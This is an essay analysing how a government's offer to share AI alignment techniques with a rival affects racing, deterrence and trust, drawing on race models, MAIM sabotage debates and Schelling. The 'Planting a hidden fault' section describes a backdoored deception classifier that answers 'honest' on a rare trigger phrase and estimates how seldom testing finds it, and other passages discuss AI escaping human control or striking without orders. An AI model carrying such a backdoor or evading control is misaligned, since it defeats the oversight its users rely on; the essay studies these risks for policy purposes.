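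*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) is about whether a laggard calms down or takes more risks. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time, and each can see how much the other knows. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A disaster is always worse for a state than losing.

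If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard waits. If they are very hostile and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning, it gambles by deploying early, though it becomes more careful if it catches up. When the laggard gambles, the leader may deploy early too, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Patell and Guest mention the related danger that governments that feel threatened by American progress might develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep pace. An offer that makes the sender look frighteningly advanced could have this effect on a capable, hostile rival.

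None of these models includes an offer. The states in them already know how dangerous the technology is and are uncertain, if at all, only about capability. They also do not choose what to reveal, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure to future work. The models can therefore help predict what happens after an offer changes a rival's view of the gap, but not the size or direction of that change.

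### Whether greater danger slows a race

Later models do vary the danger, and they disagree about its effect.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. If the risk is low, only racing is stable, in the sense that neither firm would gain by changing its behavior alone. If the risk is high, only "pacing" is stable, where the leader stops at some point and waits for safety to catch up. At intermediate risk, both are stable. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

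Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion for two states that can either pause the development of superintelligence or race towards it, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Once the harm from losing control is large enough relative to the prize, pausing is in each state's own interest. When the harm is smaller, the leader may be worried enough to pause while the laggard sees an opportunity and races. A rival that takes an offer to mean that the United States is slowing down would be in the laggard's position.

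Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gets the opposite result. In Tan's model, the race is already under way, the winner takes nearly everything, and a disaster ruins both sides no matter who causes it. The loss from a disaster appears in the payoffs from both deploying and waiting, so it cancels out when a state compares the two.

The disagreement comes from the earlier example's assumption that a rival avoids the disaster by holding back. Suppose instead that the sender will deploy anyway and is just as likely to cause a disaster. Holding back is then worth −3 to the rival if the chance of disaster is 0.1, and −6 if it is 0.2. Racing is worth 2 in the first case and −1 in the second, so it is better than holding back by 5 in both. At 0.2, the rival still races, even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had raced. Tan calls the range of such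 cases the "suicide region" and finds that it widens as the possible disaster gets worse.

Telling a rival that AI is dangerous may slow the rival down only if it thinks its own restraint would make a difference, which depends mostly on what it expects the sender to do. Washington could convince Beijing that runaway AI would be terrible and still get no restraint if American laboratories were visibly working at full speed.

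An experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives similar evidence. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised a player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Participants did not behave significantly more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60. They were more likely to make an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one, and they tended to take more risks when behind.

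The researchers found the effects of the opponent's behavior and of falling behind in exploratory analyses, after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. The risk in the experiment also fell only on the participant who took it, whereas a runaway AI would harm both sides. But if governments behave at all like these participants, a rival will pay more attention to how fast the sender is moving than to what the sender says about the danger.

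Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the speed of AI development comes from competition. In an illustrative scenario with three laboratories, AI takes 18 months to go from automating programming to surpassing scientists in every field if the laboratories race, and 69 months if they follow a common rule on how much computing power they put into research. The scenario assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which Gan treats as the upper end of a range. The common rule lowers that chance to 4.1 percent. Making every laboratory spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, instead of a twentieth, lowers it only to 53.6 percent, because each laboratory still has as much to gain from going faster.

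Much like the extra safety spending, alignment techniques given to a rival could make its AI less dangerous but would not change the prize for winning. Gan finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their findings about capabilities at once, since nobody could then get ahead. But a government offering safety methods would be most careful to leave out those findings.

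### When better methods make a rival go faster

A rival may also speed up because the techniques work. People who feel safer often take more risks, as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation. It is easy to confuse with the signal's effect because both begin with the same offer. But the signal can affect a rival within days, even one that refuses the techniques. Risk compensation requires engineers to adopt the techniques and leaders to trust the results, which probably takes months.

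Stafford and colleagues show how a safety improvement can make a race more dangerous. In one of their calculated examples, hostility is fairly low and one state leads the other. If deploying the most powerful version carries a disaster risk below about 17 percent, both states deploy it at every stage. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard waits. Above 20 percent, the leader waits too, and if the laggard catches up, both use a weaker version that they understand better. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make the race more dangerous overall, even though each attempt would be safer, because neither state would wait.

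The signal and risk compensation can work against each other, because an offer may persuade a rival that AI is more dangerous than it thought while also giving it a way to reduce the danger. Suppose again that the rival has an even chance of winning and that holding back would avoid the disaster. The rival thinks racing carries a 10 percent risk of disaster, but the true risk is 20 percent. The technique cuts the risk by a quarter.

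| What the rival receives | Risk it believes in | Value of racing | What it does | True risk from its AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 2 | Races | 20% |
| A warning that it believes | 20% | −1 | Holds back | 0% |
| A believed warning and the technique | 15% | 0.5 | Races | 15% |
| The technique, which it does not take as a warning | 7.5% | 2.75 | Races | 15% |

Sharing the technique is better than saying nothing but worse than giving a warning the rival believes, because a rival that would have held back after the warning races once it has the technique. A suspicious rival may well dismiss a warning alone as a trick to slow it down, since the sender gives up nothing by making it. Sharing a real technique may be what makes the warning believable. If so, the sender can't choose the second row of the table, and the third row is the best it can get.

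A much better technique would nearly remove the problem. If it cut the risk by nine tenths, the rival would still race, but the true risk would be only 2 percent. For this reason, Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until they can reduce the danger substantially. They also find that small improvements are more likely to help when states are very hostile, because such states deploy their most powerful systems anyway.

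Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a more encouraging result: faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. In Stafford and colleagues' model, progress makes a risky system less risky to deploy today, so there is less reason to wait, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's it shortens the time until the next system is safe, so developers lose less by waiting. A patch for a particular failure is progress of the first kind, and a research tool that speeds up the search for solutions is progress of the second. Even so, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain stable at any rate of safety progress slower than the fastest possible development.

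A sender could also ask for something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) analyze a pact in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. They find that it can sometimes enforce itself. Under such a pact, the rival would have to give up the dangerous project to keep receiving help, so it could not use the help to speed that project up.

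### When the fear is already public

By the autumn of 2026, American AI developers' worries were already public, so an offer wasn't needed to reveal them. Fudenberg and Koh record that after Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. Researchers at Anthropic had also warned that increasingly powerful models could escape human control, according to Reuters' *China, US share AI-control concerns but favour different safeguards* (2026). Concern about catastrophic risk put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

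If these warnings have already convinced Beijing that the United States is probably afraid, with a probability of 0.9, an offer raises that probability only to 0.95. This assumes the same chances of offering as before, 0.8 for a frightened government and 0.4 for one that isn't. The gain is 5 points instead of 16, so a government that held back an offer for fear of looking frightened now has much less to lose by making one.

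However, the warnings came from companies and scientists, and a rival may doubt that the government agrees with them. Some Chinese readers may not separate these groups from the government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power. Readers who do separate them would still learn from an official offer that people with the authority to commit the state are alarmed too.

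China has also published its worries about AI. It said in its account of the Shenzhen summit in November that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and keep the technology "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a policy document that Beijing released in September, lists loss of control among the risks. The Chinese company DeepSeek commissioned outsiders to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Thorbecke also reports that a Shanghai safety laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that the basic ingredients of a loss of control are already appearing and can be measured.

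Chinese officials have not been consistent about the danger. Thorbecke notes that they publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering, and Beijing has rejected the proposal to slow AI development. Neither their warnings nor their dismissals are strong evidence of what they believe, since a government could call for human control to look responsible or dismiss the danger to avoid pressure to slow down. Thorbecke still sees a reason to take the concern seriously, because a party so intent on control has little to gain from machines that might threaten its grip. The Shanghai tests also give officials evidence from Chinese researchers, which they can't easily dismiss as American scaremongering.

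If Beijing already believes that advanced AI is dangerous for everyone, an American offer can do little more to persuade it. The offer can still reveal facts about the sender, such as which failures its laboratories have found and whether it plans to slow down. In the worked example, this information makes a rival more inclined to race. A rival that already puts the risk of disaster at 0.2 and its chance of winning at 0.5 holds back, because racing is worth −1. If an offer convinces it that the sender is about to slow down, its chance of winning rises to 0.8, racing is worth 2, and it races. Public fear therefore reduces how much an offer reveals overall, but the information that remains may be the kind that encourages racing.

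So far, Beijing has had little reason to expect an American slowdown. On September 29, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. A Chinese official who compared the accord with the warnings could reasonably conclude that the Americans were frightened and racing anyway. Tan expects danger to deter nobody in that situation.

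An offer could still matter if both governments are frightened and neither is sure the other would also slow down. Roussel and colleagues describe a case in which both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each is afraid of pausing alone. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, racing and pacing are both stable, and what each side does depends on what it expects of the other. An offer could help in these situations, even if it taught the rival nothing about AI, by making the rival more confident that the sender is ready to hold back if the rival does. Fudenberg and Koh add that restraint is harder to sustain when developers can hide new capabilities for a time, because a cheat can build a longer lead before anyone responds. For its offer to have this effect, the sender would probably also have to show the rival how advanced its unreleased systems are.

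## How an offer can weaken or strengthen deterrence

A rival that suspects that a state fears its own AI may also wonder how well that state could fight with it. Deterrence means preventing an act by making the other side expect to lose more than it would gain. Between two AI powers, the act could be an armed attack, coercion such as a blockade, or a bid for decisive superiority in AI. If a state relies on AI to detect attacks, choose targets or run cyber operations, a rival that doubts the state's control over its AI will also doubt the state's ability to hit back.

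### A simple condition

David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a threat works only if the other side believes in the will and the capability behind it and expects the damage to outweigh the gain. In a simple version, the rival holds back if

p × c × D > G

where p is the chance that the state responds, c is the chance that its AI-enabled response works as ordered, D is the damage that a working response does, and G is the rival's gain from acting.

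With p = 0.8, c = 0.9 and D = 10, the rival expects a loss of 7.2. If its gain is 6, it holds back. If an offer of alignment techniques then makes the rival think the state's AI is unreliable, and c falls to 0.7, the expected loss drops to 5.6. Deterrence fails because this is less than the gain, as it is whenever c is below 0.75.

A single offer would rarely shift c that far. In the earlier example, an offer raised the probability that the sender was frightened from 0.3 to 0.46. Suppose the rival thinks the response would work 99 percent of the time if the sender is confident in its AI and 69 percent of the time if it is frightened. Then c is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.69 = 0.9 before the offer and about 0.85 afterwards, which leaves the rival's expected loss at 6.8. The rival would act only if it were more than 80 percent sure that the sender was frightened. If public warnings from AI companies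 had already made it 90 percent sure, deterrence would have failed before any offer.

Nobody has tested whether an offer would affect a rival's view of military AI. A government may fear the models its laboratories will build next year and still trust the older software in its air defenses. A nuclear arsenal that works without AI also keeps a state's largest threats credible, so any loss of deterrence would probably be limited to smaller attacks that few people expect a state to answer with nuclear weapons.

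An offer could do more harm by lowering p, if the rival concludes that an anxious government would rather give way than fight. With c still at 0.9, a fall in p from 0.8 to 0.65 lowers the expected cost to 5.85. The two terms are also connected, because a commander who distrusts a system is less likely to order its use. If both fall to 0.7, the expected cost is only 4.9.

### Better control makes threats and promises more believable

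A rival that takes a well-tested method as a sign of confidence may raise its estimates of both c and p, because a government that controls its AI well is more likely to use it. If c rises to 0.97 and p to 0.9, the expected loss from attacking rises from 7.2 to 8.7. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling wanted this kind of control in nuclear forces, which he thought should be able to survive an attack and respond with "care, control, and sensitivity".

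Good control also makes promises of restraint more believable. Deterrence depends on such promises because a rival has little reason to hold back if it expects the other side's AI to attack it anyway. Patell and Guest note that making AI systems reliably refuse certain requests is an unsolved technical problem. Even a sincere American government therefore can't guarantee that its AI would refuse to help overthrow a foreign government. They suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents where developers describe how a system should behave. But training sometimes fails to produce the specified behavior, and anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, can cheaply undo its training to refuse.

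A technique that made models follow their specifications more reliably would remove part of this obstacle. The rival could test the technique on its own models and judge how far to trust a promise based on it. The rival would still have to find out whether the sender used the technique in its military systems and whether the sender had other, secret systems.

The technique would make the rival's AI more controllable too, which would make the rival's own threats more usable. Critics of sharing nuclear locks similarly worried that safer weapons would let Moscow take more risks. If the offering state mainly wants to deter its rival, this effect may do more harm than anything the offer reveals.

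### A threat that leaves something to chance

Poorly controlled AI may frighten a rival into caution. Nuclear strategists had to explain how a leader could credibly threaten a war that would also destroy the leader's own country. Schelling (1980) gives one answer in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. A leader lets a crisis continue, knowing that it might escalate through an accident, a false alarm or panic. The opponent only has to believe that war could happen even if the leader wouldn't choose it. According to a roundtable published by the Robert Jervis International Security Studies Forum (RJISSF), this strategy assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war.

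In a nuclear crisis, a person usually still has to decide whether to escalate. An AI system might escalate before its commanders decide, or against their orders. A state with unreliable military AI could therefore be dangerous to provoke even if nobody thought its president would choose to retaliate.

But the danger deters a rival only if it depends on whether the rival attacks. Suppose again that c has fallen to 0.7, so an ordered response works with a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. In a quarter of the cases where it fails, the poorly controlled AI strikes back without orders. This adds 0.11 to the probability of retaliation and raises the expected damage from 5.6 to 6.7, so the rival holds back. If the same AI also has a 10 percent chance of striking a rival that has done nothing, the rival can expect damage of 1 even if it holds back. Attacking then adds only 5.7 to the expected damage,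 so the rival attacks.

| The sender's AI | Expected damage if the rival attacks | Expected damage if it holds back | Difference | Does a gain of 6 tempt the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well controlled | 8.7 | 0 | 8.7 | No |
| As the rival saw it before the offer | 7.2 | 0 | 7.2 | No |
| Unreliable, never strikes without orders | 5.6 | 0 | 5.6 | Yes |
| Unreliable, may strike without orders if attacked | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 | No |
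| Unreliable, may strike without orders at any time | 6.7 | 1 | 5.7 | Yes |

Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" works only if the danger grows with provocation and subsides when the crisis ends. An AI system that has escaped human control may be just as dangerous to a peaceful rival as to an aggressive one, in which case it gives the rival no reason to behave well. A government that offers to share methods of control also weakens the threat, because it is visibly trying to reduce the risk on which the threat depends. The argument is speculative, since no state has yet relied on fear of its own runaway AI to deter an attack.

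### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state can threaten to retaliate only if it will still be able to do so after the rival has acted. Tan contrasts a nuclear standoff with a race for artificial general intelligence on this point. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the other side's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I a fixed cost. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

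[I + (1 − π)D] / π

With D = 10 and I = 1, the prize must exceed 100 if π is 0.1, but only 12 if π is 0.5. In Tan's AI race, nobody can punish a winner that keeps control of its system, so a threat against a bid for AI superiority has to be a threat to stop it before it succeeds.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a strategy based on such threats, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could start by covertly interfering with training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would have reason to intervene whether or not the leading state could control its AI. A superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, would endanger everyone if the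 state lost control of it, and could let the state dominate everyone else if it kept control.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* splits the prediction into three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence (70 percent). It would respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent). The United States would then back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that the threat works roughly as predicted.

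#### Can sabotage stop a determined state?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a state from pursuing its AI program. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, their assessment of the proposal for RAND, they object that a state that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it might as well try. For instance, if success is worth 10 and the project costs 2, a state will go ahead unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 80 percent. If the saboteurs also inflict further damage of 5, a chance above 53 percent is enough to deter it.

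In the MIRI essay, Abecassis doubts that sabotage could be so reliable, because developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy, and even the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. The threat would probably have to include attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would carry a much greater risk of war.

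Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that large data centers are hard to hide underground, laboratories have lax security, and foreign powers could block chip supplies for months or years. A state could protect its projects, but this would take time and money away from research. Doing so while refusing to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if protection made cyberattacks and covert sabotage ineffective, rivals would have only missiles left to threaten with.

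#### Would anyone know when to act?

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. Abecassis objects that AI is already speeding up research gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Jason Ross Arnold adds in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that visible signs can be misleading. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence. It could also miss a better algorithm, because an algorithm doesn't require new buildings.

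Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for talks and for small acts of sabotage as warnings.

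In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr still fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's laboratories for a reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute that danger to the race itself, and think that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce it. They disagree largely about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no state could seize control at a single moment. If so, the two countries could formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and protect their own well enough that an attack would not be worthwhile. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience to deter conflict.

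### Whether an admission of fear invites sabotage

An offer that reveals fear could make sabotage more or less attractive to the rival. Suppose that an uncontrolled American superintelligence would do China 10 units of harm, and that the American government would do as much harm if it used a controlled one to dominate China. Sabotage would prevent this harm, but the resulting retaliation and risk of war would do China 6 units of harm.

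| What China believes | Chance that the US loses control | Chance of domination if it keeps control | Expected harm without sabotage | Is sabotage worth 6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the offer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.5 | No |
| The US has good reason to be afraid | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6.5 | Yes |
| The same, but its intentions are better than China thought | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5.1 | No |
| The US has good reason to be afraid and is 40 percent likely to stop in time | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.9 | No |

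If the offer only makes China more afraid that the Americans will lose control of their AI, it makes sabotage more attractive here. That fear has no effect if China already regards domination as certain, because the expected harm is then 10 whether or not the Americans keep control. The offer reduces the motive for sabotage if it also persuades China that the sender means well or is about to stop. A technique that works also reduces the motive by making a loss of control less likely, but only if China believes the Americans are using it themselves.

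The calculation assumes that sabotage always succeeds. If it prevented the harm only half the time, even the expected harm of 6.5 would not justify a cost of 6. The critics' doubts about sabotage are therefore also reasons to expect that an offer won't provoke it. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers preventive war unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely when a state is trying to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than when it is trying to prevent someone else from getting one. If so, a Chinese government that was behind might have more reason to fear an American attack than the United States would have to fear a Chinese one, and an offer to make China's AI safer could somewhat reassure it.

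A government might find it easier to back down if it had already admitted fear. Delaney suggests that the United States could give in to Chinese threats while saying it had slowed down because of its own safety concerns. That explanation would be easier to believe, at home and in Beijing, if Washington had been offering to share safety methods for some time.

Misunderstanding an offer could still make things worse. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines whether a small chance of attack could grow because each side fears what the other fears. Washington might worry that Beijing would take an offer as a sign of an imminent American breakthrough, and so protect American data centers. Beijing might then take that protection as confirmation of the breakthrough. All of this remains theory, because no state has openly adopted MAIM or had to interpret an offer of alignment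 techniques while considering sabotage.

### Frightened rivals and ambitious ones

The political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two explanations of how conflicts begin. In the spiral model, each side mistakes the other's precautions for aggression and responds with precautions of its own. Threats make a frightened rival more hostile, and conciliation calms it. In the deterrence model, conciliation emboldens an ambitious rival. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the rival believes it frightened or coerced the other side into a concession, so it makes further demands and backs them with threats. If the other side then decides to stand firm, the rival may not believe it and may go too far, which leads to war.

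Both models fit the earlier condition for deterrence, that the expected cost of an attack must exceed the gain. Suppose an offer lowers the expected cost from 7.2 to 5.6. Before the offer, a frightened rival expects to gain 6 from attacking, including 2 from removing a danger to itself. If the offer convinces it that the danger isn't real, its gain falls to 4, and it still holds back. An ambitious rival expects to gain 6 with or without the offer, so it attacks once the cost falls to 5.6.

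Good Authority, a political science publication, sums up Jervis's answer to which model is right as "it depends", and it depends above all on what the rival wants. But neither state can see the other's intentions. A government can also be both frightened and ambitious. China might sincerely fear American AI and also want control of Taiwan, so an offer could ease that fear but embolden it over Taiwan.

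Acemoglu (2023) and a co-author model both ideas mathematically. In one model, states face the same dilemma repeatedly and gradually learn about each other, but they can still fall into spirals and cycles of conflict because they observe each other's actions imperfectly. An offer that the rival mistakes for a trick or a surrender could start such a spiral even if both sides wanted peace.

### Do leaders read concessions as weakness?

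The usual evidence that concessions weaken deterrence is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. The following August, Hitler told his generals that the enemy leaders he had seen at Munich were "little worms", and then he invaded Poland. Gorbachev's concessions are evidence against this, since they mostly improved American opinion of the Soviet Union and the United States did not respond with an attack.

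Studies that go beyond famous cases disagree about whether backing down affects how opponents later treat a country. *Calculating Credibility*, by the political scientist Daryl Press, examines how leaders judged their opponents' threats in the 1930s and in Cold War crises. Press found that they looked mainly at the opponent's current military power and interests and paid little attention to whether it had backed down before. This was true even of German leaders after Britain and France gave way at Munich. *Revisiting Reputation*, a later study by Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, found that countries that had backed down in a dispute were more likely to face new challenges. Both findings can be true if backing down makes a country more likely to be challenged but matters less once a crisis is under way.

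A concession that works may also attract less study than one that fails, because scholars examine wars more closely than crises that end without war. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) thought it impossible to draw definitive conclusions about how misperception affects war, because both take so many forms.

None of this evidence concerns alignment techniques, and offering them is only loosely comparable to backing down. A state that retreats in a dispute gives up something it was contesting, while a state that shares a test for deceptive behavior surrenders no territory and withdraws no threat. If the sender also gains from a safer rival, the rival can attribute the offer to self-interest rather than weakness. Patell and Guest answer the charge that reassurance is a concession by arguing that the United States would show restraint for its own benefit, as it did when it designed nuclear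 forces for stability even though this somewhat reduced its ability to win a nuclear war. A self-interested offer is therefore poor evidence of weakness, as well as of goodwill. A rival would have more reason to suspect weakness if the offer came just after the rival had made a threat, or if the sender gave up something else at the same time, such as its export controls on chips.

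## Why a rival may dismiss the offer as manipulation

A rival may decide that an offer of alignment techniques is a trick rather than a sign of goodwill or weakness. The sender might want to slow the rival down, plant a hidden fault in its systems, learn its secrets or impress other countries.

### When an offer leaves trust unchanged or lowers it

Suppose that before any offer, the rival is 60 percent sure that the other state is sincere, meaning that it wants the technique to work and the rival to use it. Otherwise, the state is a manipulator that makes offers only to gain an advantage. By Bayes' rule, how far an offer moves the rival's 60 percent estimate depends only on the ratio between a sincere state's chance of making it and a manipulator's. If both are equally likely to make the offer, the estimate stays at 60 percent, as with cheap talk.

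| Chance that a sincere state offers | Chance that a manipulator offers | Probability of sincerity after an offer | Probability of sincerity after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 75% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 43% | 82% |

In the last row, an offer lowers trust by 17 points, while saying nothing would have raised it by 22. This could easily happen, because a sincere government may hesitate over capability spillover and critics at home, while a manipulator can offer something it knows to be useless. Similarly, if owners of faulty cars are more likely to insist on supplying the mechanic, a used-car buyer should be wary of a seller who does so.

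The rival can also examine what it has received. Its engineers can read the code if the sender publishes it, repeat the sender's experiments on their own models, or rebuild the technique from a description. How much these checks help depends on the trick the rival suspects.

### Slowing the rival down

An alignment technique can delay the developer that uses it. Testing a model before release takes time, and safety training uses chips that could have made the model more capable. If a Chinese laboratory releases a major model every six months and American tests add six weeks to each, it will release about five models in three years instead of six. American laboratories lose as much time if they run the same tests, but if they export the tests without running them, the Chinese laboratory falls a release behind.

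Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecom industry expert, expressed this suspicion about American companies that called for slower AI development in September 2026. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," Ma told the Global Times (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*).

Chinese engineers could read open code to see how much computing power the tests need, run the tests to measure the delay, and rebuild them without the wasteful parts. But the doubt would remain, because they would still need evidence of whether American laboratories accept the same delay at home.

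*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that Beijing criticized, proposes one possible source of such evidence. Every leading AI company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Evaluators with that access could confirm that a laboratory had held back a model for six weeks. But Amodei's example of an evaluator is METR, an American organization, and Chinese officials might not believe its findings. They would be more likely to believe Chinese evaluators, but Washington would probably refuse to let them in for fear of spying.

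### Planting a hidden fault

A backdoor is a secret way to change what a system does, usually with an input that only its maker knows. A handicap is a cruder fault that makes the system worse at some task or keeps its evaluators from noticing some kind of failure. Some Pakistanis had a similar fear that American nuclear safeguards might contain a kill switch.

Open code helps the rival only if the fault is in the code. Many alignment tools also include a trained model, a file of numbers that nobody can read like a program. Suppose an American classifier for detecting deception has a backdoor that makes it answer "honest" whenever a rare phrase appears, and one input in a million contains that phrase. If the rival runs 10,000 random tests, it has about a 1 percent chance of finding the backdoor. Even with a million tests, the chance is only 63 percent. Repeating the sender's experiments works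 much better for finding a handicap than a backdoor, since a tool that performs badly in general will also perform badly in the rival's tests.

Rebuilding the technique locally removes more of the doubt, because Chinese engineers who write their own code, collect their own data and train the classifier from scratch don't inherit anything hidden in the American files. They could still inherit a flaw in the design. For example, the sender might know that its test misses one kind of deception and not say so.

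Cryptographers have faced this problem with published designs that the US National Security Agency (NSA) helped shape. In the 1970s, the agency advised IBM on the Data Encryption Standard, and both kept secret their reasons for choosing certain tables of numbers in it. Many people suspected a backdoor. Around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful method of attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. IBM's designers had already known about the attack and had chosen the tables to withstand it.

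Suspicion was better founded with Dual EC, a random number generator that the NSA promoted in the 2000s. Its design was public, but in 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever picked two of its constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. The US standards agency withdrew it in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion. Users could have protected themselves by generating their own constants. A rival that rebuilds an alignment technique should likewise choose its own training data, test questions and thresholds.

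Chinese security officials may also object to political bias that the sender never thought of as a fault. If Americans did the rating in RLHF, they would pass on some of their political opinions to the model. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, put political security first in a September 2026 essay on AI risks. China could use the method with Chinese raters, but officials would probably not welcome a reward model trained on American ratings.

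### Collecting intelligence

Talks about safety methods can reveal a lot about the systems that need them. Engineers who ask why a test for self-copying keeps raising alarms are telling the other side how their model behaves. Chinese developers have much that such talks could expose. Only five of the ten leading ones published safety evaluation results with any release over the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). SCSP cites reports that DeepSeek tests its models for severe risks without publishing the results.

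Advocates of dialogue want some of the same information that spies want. Thorbecke argues that each government needs to see what the other fears about AI and how it is responding, or suspicion will become an excuse for reckless acceleration. Jeannette Chu, the former export control official who spoke of exploiting China's vulnerabilities, also called dialogue a matter of American "self-preservation" in the remarks that Chow reported. A Chinese official can't easily tell from an American's questions whether the answers will go to a safety institute or an intelligence agency.

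Publishing the code removes most of this suspicion. Chinese engineers can download it without telling anyone, run it on computers with no outside connection, and keep the results to themselves. They can also reproduce the American experiments or rebuild the method in private. But the sender then doesn't learn whether the technique was useful, and the two sides lose the regular contact that might have built trust.

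If the states do want contact, the sender can make its offer look less like spying by giving as much information as it asks for. For example, an American team could expose a weakness first by describing a failure in its own model before asking about Chinese models. If the team only asks questions, it will look like it is gathering intelligence, even if that isn't its purpose.

### Impressing other countries

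A government may make an offer because it expects the rival to refuse and look reckless to other countries. China has reason to watch for this, since it is competing with the United States for influence over those countries. Thorbecke reports that Beijing has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and is backing two United Nations initiatives. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Xi has also called for an AI governance framework among the countries of the Global South. If the United States announced an offer at the United Nations, Chinese diplomats could reasonably take it as a bid for those countries' support.

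Checking the technique can't rule out propaganda, because a flawless method can still be offered for publicity. Publishing the code can calm the rival's fears of spying, but it may also deepen its suspicion of propaganda, since sharing a technique with everyone earns more praise than sharing it privately.

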